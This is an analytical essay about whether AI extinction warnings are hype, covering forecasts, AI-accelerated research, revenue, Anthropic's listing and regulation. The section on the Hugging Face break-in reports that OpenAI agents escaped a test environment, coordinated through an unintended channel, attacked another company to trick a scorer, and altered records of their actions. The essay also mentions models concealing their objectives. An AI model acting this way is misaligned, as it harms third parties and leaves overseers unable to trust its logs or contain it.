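Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, has also moved its dates in both directions. It moved them later during 2025, as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) reports. Kokotajlo and two co-authors of the AI 2027 scenario also signed that statement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved the dates earlier, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed them in August, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland,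 Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then moved them much earlier.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI, which does virtually everything at least as well as top people | Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) and 2031 (Larsen) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
| April 2026 | AI that a company would sooner keep than its human programmers | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
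| August 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human ones | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | All the authors think it likely in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |

Because the milestones differ, the table shows which way the forecasts moved more reliably than how far. People who wanted only to alarm the public would be unlikely to have spent 2025 moving their dates later. The November change is harder to assess. The forecasters based it mainly on one new estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. If the estimate is right, they had underestimated AI. They also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

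Company leaders have a worse record with near dates. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Fourteen months later Anthropic said that Claude wrote 80% of the company's own merged code (cited in Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Amodei's dates were wrong even for Anthropic, although many programmers in 2025 would have dismissed 80% as hype too. Elon Musk predicted in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, but it was not.

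People without a product to sell have made the same mistake. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked part-time at Google, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists are still at work, and Hinton has conceded he was wrong about the timing. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of his eight main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong.

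The charge of hype best fits Amodei and Musk, who gave short timelines without publishing a method. The AI Futures Project's dates may also prove wrong, but the project publishes its models, uncertainty and mistakes.

### Forecasts by sceptics

Sceptics have made fewer dated predictions, and some think making them is misguided. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that scenario forecasting makes sense only within their opponents' worldview. When those opponents ask what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answer, "pretty much like the world in 2025".

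Sceptics have made several predictions that underestimated AI. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that no model trained on text alone, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that making models bigger would not give them real understanding, and two months later he listed five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029. One was to cook competently in any kitchen, which remains a good test. Another was to translate any proof in the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check, and that prediction already looks likely to fail. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean,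 a language for computer-checked proofs. The Lean community certified it the next day.

Marcus's short-term predictions, which concern reliability and deadlines, have been more accurate. He correctly predicted that nobody would find a robust way to stop models from making up facts during 2024 and that, contrary to Musk's prediction, AGI would not arrive in 2025. His failed predictions treated a current weakness as a lasting limit.

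Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They can point to electricity and other past technologies as precedents, but they rejected extinction estimates partly because no past case resembles superintelligence closely enough. The lack of a close precedent also weakens a 50-year forecast about what AI will not be able to do.

### What the two sides predicted together

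The joint statement of November 2025 grew out of a workshop that July, where several participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, wrote the first draft. Kapoor and colleagues thought a single AI system might match or beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI might still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight to Paris, at the end of 2029.

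The first prediction is well on course. When Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, came out in January 2025, the leading models scored below 10%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

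The Remote Labor Index partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that test scores show little about real work. It measures how often AI agents do at least as well as a professional on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. A year later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a very rapid rise on something close to paid work. The model still fell short on more than half the projects, the sort of unreliability both sides had expected.

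Other shared predictions now look too cautious. Kapoor and colleagues expected that in early 2029 AI still wouldn't be able to "independently discover new science". Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so it wasn't fully independent, but Alpöge also said Claude had pulled far ahead near the end. Kapoor and colleagues also expected that, before strong AGI, automating one part of AI research would make another part the bottleneck, so research would accelerate "but not dramatically so".

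### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Two months before the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. As late as September 2026, futurist Ramez Naam's essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* set out the sceptical case (Naam, 2026). Six weeks later METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of Anthropic.

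METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on its models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

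A doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles to four units while computing power still adds one, better methods must add three. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that methods are improving two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple formula, output rises with the square root of labour if the computing power for experiments stays the same, so two to three times the output needs four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the present boost to labour at roughly tenfold.

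Anthropic's staff informally reported that their productivity rose about twelvefold. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because people judge their own productivity badly. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had saved them time.

METR's main estimate is also uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest, and outsiders cannot check the rest. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other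 developers, and adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to list its shares, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. This gave the company a reason to welcome the conclusion, but METR's staff saw the withheld data, which is a check that ordinary marketing claims lack.

METR's study is evidence that AI is accelerating AI research, though critics can still say that nobody has shown a runaway process. METR measured a faster pace over one year at one company, where people still direct the work. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that is a judgement about the future. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from the new figures in several ways, and their central dates for an AI that outperforms the best human researchers ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. The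 starting evidence was the same each time, so the spread of more than a year comes from the choice of model.

### How fast people are putting AI to use

Revenue is a rough measure of diffusion, because it shows what customers will pay for. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, made up a rising share of the total.

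This growth fits badly with any suggestion that nobody wants AI. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect firms to buy AI long before they reorganise around it. OpenAI's $20 billion at the end of 2025 was also still small, at about a fiftieth of one per cent of the world's annual output. Forecasters who extrapolated from benchmarks to jobs, as Hinton did with radiologists, have usually expected too much too soon, while those who forecast sales have expected too little. A prediction of mass unemployment by a particular year needs evidence about employers, which mathematical proofs and high scores on reasoning tests don't provide.

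### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI investigated and asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine part of the episode. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what they found. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a system that OpenAI had not meant them to use for that purpose, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. By then the agents could produce answers without properly solving the problems. The outside investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. Agents also altered records of their own actions. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until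 about a week after the breach.

Some accounts made this sound stranger than it was. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a widely read version in which three secret AI "civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, republished a rebuttal by the consciousness researcher Anil Seth, who objected to talk of agents that were "giddy with excitement" or that "died trying". Seth accepted that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things, but thought such language distracted from OpenAI's lax containment and obscured the causes. He also wrote that agents follow their code, as water runs down a slope. But nobody at OpenAI had written an instruction to attack another company, and safety advocates worry about exactly this gap between what developers intend and what training produces.

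Other critics thought the attack was less impressive than the reaction to it. Constantin's *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that it had reached four accounts and that researchers called it noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Manach's French report, *Le storytelling autour de la sécurité des agents IA* (2026), faulted OpenAI for giving the analysis to people without relevant experience or expertise. These criticisms are good reasons not to treat the incident as proof of superhuman hacking. They are less reassuring about containment, because a crude attack that should have been easy to stop went on for days without OpenAI noticing.

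*Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) goes further and blames the panic on observers who uncritically accepted the industry's story about powerful agents. Higgins argues that the agents were following a logical path that nobody had properly closed off, not "cheating" or "hacking". Poor restrictions explain how the agents got out, but not the altered records. The story also did not begin as publicity for OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, and OpenAI's later report described failures in its own monitoring.

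The incident is good evidence that training can produce agents that break into other people's systems to deceive a scorer. But it doesn't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. OpenAI had removed safeguards that its public products carry, and had given the agents unusually large resources for problems that may have been impossible. It did not publish the agents' instructions, and the outside investigators examined only one week of activity. The incident does support a joint statement that sceptics had also signed, in which Kapoor and colleagues agreed that AI systems would continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests did not detect, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned.

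### From capability to catastrophe

None of this shows that AI will kill everyone. An agent that breaks rules to get a better score is pursuing a narrow aim, and a catastrophe would require it, or its successors, to gain lasting power over people who were trying to stop it. Marcus expects superintelligence to exist eventually, but he has never seen an advocate give a sophisticated explanation of how it would kill the whole species, and he found the scenario in Soares and Yudkowsky's book unconvincing. Advocates often reply that a person can expect to lose to a chess program without being able to predict its moves. That reply helps only once they have shown that an AI would be trying to defeat people and would have the means to do it.

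An AI capability can reach the level at which people should start to worry while the systems that have it still pose little danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

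Forecasts of extinction are also almost impossible to score. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, as Hubinger roughly does, and another puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, the first person will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. An observer who initially found them equally credible should then favour the sceptic by only 53 to 47.

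## Do warnings bring the industry money and favourable rules?

An accurate warning can still be profitable, so the accuracy of past AI forecasts doesn't show whether warnings help AI companies. To show that they do, a critic has to know what investors, customers and legislators would have done without the warnings. Nobody can observe that, so the best available evidence is records of people explaining at the time why they gave money, and comparisons between companies that warned and companies that didn't.

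### The money that started OpenAI and DeepMind

The critics' best evidence is private correspondence. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI that December.

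Musk testified in 2026 about why he helped found OpenAI, in his lawsuit accusing it of betraying its non-profit mission. He told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and, as Fortune (2026) reported, traced OpenAI's origin to Google co-founder Larry Page calling him a "specieist" for siding with humans against machines. According to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’*, lawyers disputed how much safety had mattered to him, and the lawsuit gave him an obvious reason to stress it. But in February 2016, long before the lawsuit, he told a colleague that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won.

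The founders announced commitments of $1 billion but raised much less. Musk had proposed that figure because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI (2024) disclosed that the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk puts his gifts at $38 million, quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. Fear of what Google might build helped to raise perhaps $135 million, though the emails don't show why the other donors gave. That is very little for a company now worth more than $850 billion, but OpenAI might not have started without it.

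OpenAI's founders hardly appealed to fear in public. Altman and Musk's drafts of the announcement promised AI that would benefit humanity as a whole and did not mention extinction. Musk reminded Altman that its purpose was to attract talented researchers. The mission also let OpenAI pay lower wages. In early 2016 its usual offer was a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, and one candidate who was close to accepting earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in shares.

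The danger of AI persuaded OpenAI's founders more than how soon it might arrive. Altman's email contained no forecast of when AI would arrive. In February 2016, Musk thought DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. The danger alone might have led the founders to campaign against AI, but they also thought AI was inevitable.

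DeepMind is a less clear case. In a February 2023 post, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window", meaning beyond what respectable people would discuss. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, confirms that Yudkowsky connected DeepMind with Peter Thiel. Hagey also reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders, and that Thiel's later conversations with Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the founding of OpenAI. But Yudkowsky had begun as an enthusiast for superintelligence, and it is hard to know whether he impressed Thiel with its danger or its promise, since both depend on the idea that machines will one day outthink people.

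### An essay that became a hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner's investors were clearly persuaded by his claim that AGI was near. He published his 165-page essay predicting AGI by 2027 in June 2024, and launched an investment fund, Situational Awareness, at about the same time. The fund's first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, quotes his pitch: "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." An investor who thought AGI was dangerous but fifty years away would have had no reason to buy shares in chipmakers and power companies in 2024.

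*Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a compilation of the fund's official filings, lets readers separate the money he raised from the money he made. By March 2026 the main fund had raised $1.76 billion from 93 investors, and an offshore fund had raised another $24 million from two. The firm then reported $9.3 billion in assets, including borrowed money. Investors had put in about a fifth of that total.

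The fund reached $45 billion before it nearly collapsed in July 2026. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how traders worried that spending on AI was bringing no clear returns, and some of the fund's largest holdings fell by 30%. Aschenbrenner had borrowed three or four dollars for every dollar of capital, so his banks demanded more collateral, and he had to sell most of his listed shares at a discount. The fund was left with about $10 billion. Even so, Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reported that it was up 88.5% for the year to the end of September.

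This is good evidence that predicting AGI soon can attract capital, but weaker evidence that the essay did so alone. Friedman had reportedly got to know Aschenbrenner through an earlier blog post, and some of the money may have followed the fund's 47% gain in the first half of 2025. Much of the money also did not go to AI companies. When a fund buys listed shares, it pays the previous shareholders, and the company gains only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money later.

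Some safety researchers were angry and told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. A former colleague said that many people agreed with his arguments but disapproved of raising money from AGI hype "even if the hype is justified".

### Most of the largest companies play the danger down

The advocates' point that some AI companies rarely mention catastrophe applies most clearly to the largest ones. At the end of 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Among the current heads of very large technology firms, only Musk had said outright that AI threatened human existence. The other heads mostly dismissed the idea or avoided it.

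| Executive | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | 2018 | Thought fears of an "AI overlord" were "overhyped" |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | April 2023 | Said the downside was that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | June 2023 | "Not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast" |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | November 2023 | Had never worried about AI, which was "no different than how microwaves work" |
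| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | April 2024 | Thought nothing the field would build in the next year came close to posing an existential risk |

There were exceptions among less senior executives, such as Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. But Nvidia, the company that gained most from the AI boom, had one of the leaders most dismissive of such warnings. Its value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

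These statements are better evidence of motive than of the warnings' effect. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that issue warnings, so if the warnings bring those companies money, Nvidia profits without issuing any itself. A company may prefer to leave the warnings to others. But according to the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. Zuckerberg therefore does not seem to have thought of the warnings as free advertising.

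The two executives best known for warning also became more optimistic about AI as their companies grew. In June 2015 Altman said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. By November 2023 he didn't think people would go extinct, and in an essay published in September 2024 the only danger he mentioned was disruption to jobs. The next month Dario Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how good the future could be, partly to correct his reputation as a pessimist.

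One explanation is that investors, lawyers and the threat of regulation gave both men reasons to sound reassuring. If so, they judged that fear was bad for business, at least for a large company. Another, more cynical explanation is that a founder uses fear to attract money and staff while his company is small, then drops it when regulators start to listen. Under either explanation, warnings are more useful to a start-up than to an established firm.

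Amodei's later conduct fits neither account well. Anthropic filed confidentially to list its shares on June 1, 2026. Days later, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its rivals agreed and someone could enforce the slowdown, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Bloomberg noted that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". In September, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. Anthropic's warnings therefore became stronger as it prepared to sell shares, the reverse of what happened in 2024.

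### The dispute over Claude Mythos

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in April 2026, saying the model was too dangerous to release to the public. Brian Phillips, a writer for The Ringer, thought the industry had made this move before. *The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) quotes him, and its subtitle puts the pitch more sharply, suggesting that a machine able to destroy the world could greatly help a hedge fund.

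In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI got a lot of publicity for a model that later seemed harmless. Anyone who remembered this had reason to doubt the announcement about Mythos, but one false alarm doesn't prove that a later warning is also false, especially when it concerns a far more capable system.

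Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, concluded that people should almost entirely discount what AI companies claim until someone independent can verify it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives a reason the companies might still be right. Their staff work with new models weeks before the public does and have early training data on future models months ahead, so they often warn about progress nobody else can see.

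The publicity might have made up for the revenue that Anthropic lost by withholding Mythos, if it increased sales of the company's other models or raised its valuation. Testing this would require knowing how many customers came to Anthropic because of Mythos, and the company's growth has other good explanations. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and SpaceX largely to its early focus on selling to businesses.

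Anthropic's sales later in the year also seem to have depended on how good its models were. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. This was slow growth by the company's standards. He blamed unpopular models, a strong new rival from OpenAI and customers' concerns about data retention, and noted that some people also blamed the season. The quarter included the three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when Anthropic's name was attached to the most widely read extinction warning in years. Three weeks is too short to show much, since large customers take longer than that to sign contracts, but there is no sign in these figures that the warning produced a rush of business.

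### What Anthropic told its investors

The prospectus that a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public is a useful check on the theory that danger attracts investors. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside Anthropic shared this concern. The company also disclosed that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

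Journalists were struck by the length of Anthropic's risk section. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks, against 38 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, published a chart showing 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. But the same chart shows 50,400 words for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and is not known for predicting catastrophe. Most of Anthropic's 93 pages also concern ordinary matters, such as keeping staff and complying with regulations.

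The law explains much of the rest because, as Ortutay points out, companies must disclose the risks of buying their shares. If a company left out a danger its own chief executive talks about and that danger materialised, shareholders would have grounds to sue. The risk section is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic thinks warning of catastrophe is good for business.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played the danger down. By his reading, it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem and tried to sound as much like a normal business as it could. He also noticed that its business plan centred on "closing the loop", by which he meant recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals without this. That supports the critics on one point, since Anthropic asked investors to pay for the prospect that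 safety advocates fear most, although it presented that prospect as a competitive advantage.

The founders' letter in the prospectus comes closer to the pitch that critics describe. The founders wrote that building AI means harnessing "cognition itself" and that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good. They said they founded Anthropic largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The letter links danger to power, as Michael Serazio says such pitches do, and presents Anthropic as the answer. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, reports that critics objected to this combination.

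Some analysts saw the danger mainly as bad for business. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview before the listing, an analyst cited legal liability, tighter regulation, more spending on security, slower releases and a loss of business customers' trust. The analyst also called safety central to Anthropic's brand, so customers worried about AI might prefer to buy from the company that seems most concerned about it.

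### What prices can show about cause

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when its shares began trading on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That beat the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June. Anthropic ended the day worth $1.75 trillion, up from $965 billion in June. Amodei's call for a slowdown and the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger came between those two valuations.

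The price does not show that the warnings helped to raise it, and Axios's September report that the listing was expected to value the company at up to $2 trillion does not show that they lowered it, because too much else happened. Anthropic's revenue had grown quickly. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, adds that investors were worried about the debt paying for data centres, that Nvidia's chief executive had resigned in a scandal the week before, and that politicians who opposed data centres were about to take control of Congress.

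Economists usually deal with this problem through an event study. They compare a share's movement in the days around a piece of news with the movement they would expect given the rest of the market, and repeat this for many similar events so that coincidences average out. Nobody could do this with Anthropic's shares before November because the public could not trade them. Prediction markets offered a rough substitute, and Mowshowitz used them to estimate that the third-quarter results had lowered the company's expected value by about 4%. A researcher could look for a similar movement after Coxon's post, though one event would prove little.

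In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. They reasoned that people who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest to attract money, so news that made either outcome seem closer should raise long-term yields. On average, yields fell after the releases and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, that means investors expected slower growth or thought extreme outcomes, whether paradise or extinction, had become less likely. This is evidence that the releases did not convince bond investors that AGI was about to transform the world. It doesn't show how investors in AI companies respond to releases, or how any investors respond to warnings.

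A clear rise in a company's share price after a warning could mean that investors believed an exaggeration, as critics suppose. But if Axios is right that insiders see progress early, investors might instead have learned something true about the company's technology. To tell which, a researcher would have to check whether the gain lasted once outsiders had tested the technology.

The answer also depends on whose gain the researcher measures. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI, and a fifth of it goes to a company known for its warnings. If a new warning cuts total spending by a tenth but raises that company's share to a quarter, the company's sales rise from $20 billion to $22.5 billion while the industry loses $10 billion. Doom marketing could therefore be good for Anthropic but bad for AI companies as a whole. It could also help Nvidia and hurt the company that issues the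 warning, if customers decided they wanted AI but preferred to buy it from a less alarming competitor.

### What the companies wanted from government

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get favourable rules. This implies that companies which warn of catastrophe should welcome laws meant to prevent it. A test came in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required safety plans from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, although Altman had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained many of them and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he vetoed it.

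The companies that warned therefore took different sides. The law was also poorly suited to crushing small rivals, since its $100 million threshold exempted nearly all of them. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules to a separate law in each state. That position is reasonable, but it commits the company to little when Congress is unlikely to pass any such rules. Altman had asked Congress for regulation in 2023, but when a legislature first passed a law of the kind the warnings seemed to call for, his company opposed it.

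Political spending followed a similar pattern. In August 2025 opponents of state AI laws launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers, who apparently expected regulation to cost them money, included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic gave a smaller sum, $20 million, to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift fits Sacks's claim that Anthropic wants regulation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings. The gift alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

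Anthropic's reputation for caution did not win over the federal government. Nolan reports that Anthropic would not allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that in February 2026 President Trump responded by announcing an order for every federal agency to give up its technology. The Department of War designated the company a national security risk, and Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide. The dispute was about how the government may use AI, not about extinction, so it shows only that taking a stand on safety can hurt a company.

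The companies' public calls for restraint usually come with a condition. Such a call can be sincere, but it commits a company to little until the others agree to it. Amodei told CNBC on the day of the listing that AI had made it possible to drive at 200 miles an hour, and that Anthropic would perhaps choose 90 and spend the difference on safety. He also promised, in remarks quoted by Huamani, to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would let independent evaluators work inside it but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

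The main federal response to the alarm of September 2026 was a mild, voluntary accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who called a similar set of promises toothless in 2023, could cite this as another case in which the industry warned of catastrophe and escaped binding rules. The accord did favour the companies if the alternative was a strict law, but if the alternative was no action at all, the alarm left them with slightly more to do, including Nvidia and Meta, whose leaders had played the danger down.

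Warnings can also help the companies' opponents in court. On November 12 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity. The suit may fail, and a court would need more than a chief executive's opinion to stop an industry. But an executive who has publicly predicted a disaster will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The order the plaintiffs want would also bind competitors who never made the prediction.

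## Do warnings change what people believe and attend to?

Critics say warnings that AI might wipe out humanity distract the public from the harm AI already does and make AI seem more capable than it is. Researchers have tested the distraction claim directly, at least in surveys, but there is less evidence on the second claim.

### What critics mean by distraction

When the pause letter appeared in 2023, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, complained that it "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". She thought the signatories had missed some major concerns: Google and Microsoft were about to dominate the American AI market, many creative workers might lose their jobs, and companies were exaggerating what their products could do. The Federal Trade Commission had warned companies about such exaggeration the month before.

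*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) applied the argument to the warnings of September 2026. By then Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for slower development. Lennard thought guessing whether they meant it was a waste of time. Whatever they believed, she wrote, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But that opposition had grown during three years of extinction warnings. The warnings evidently did not prevent it, though it might have grown faster without them.

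### What the argument has to assume

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument. On their reading, it rests on the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. It also requires the premise that these effects draw attention away from present harms.

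Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect was real, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT had probably caused both the investment and the worry. Executives also dominate policy debates in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down the dangers of their products. AI companies also can't easily ignore present harms. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, Google's chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline.

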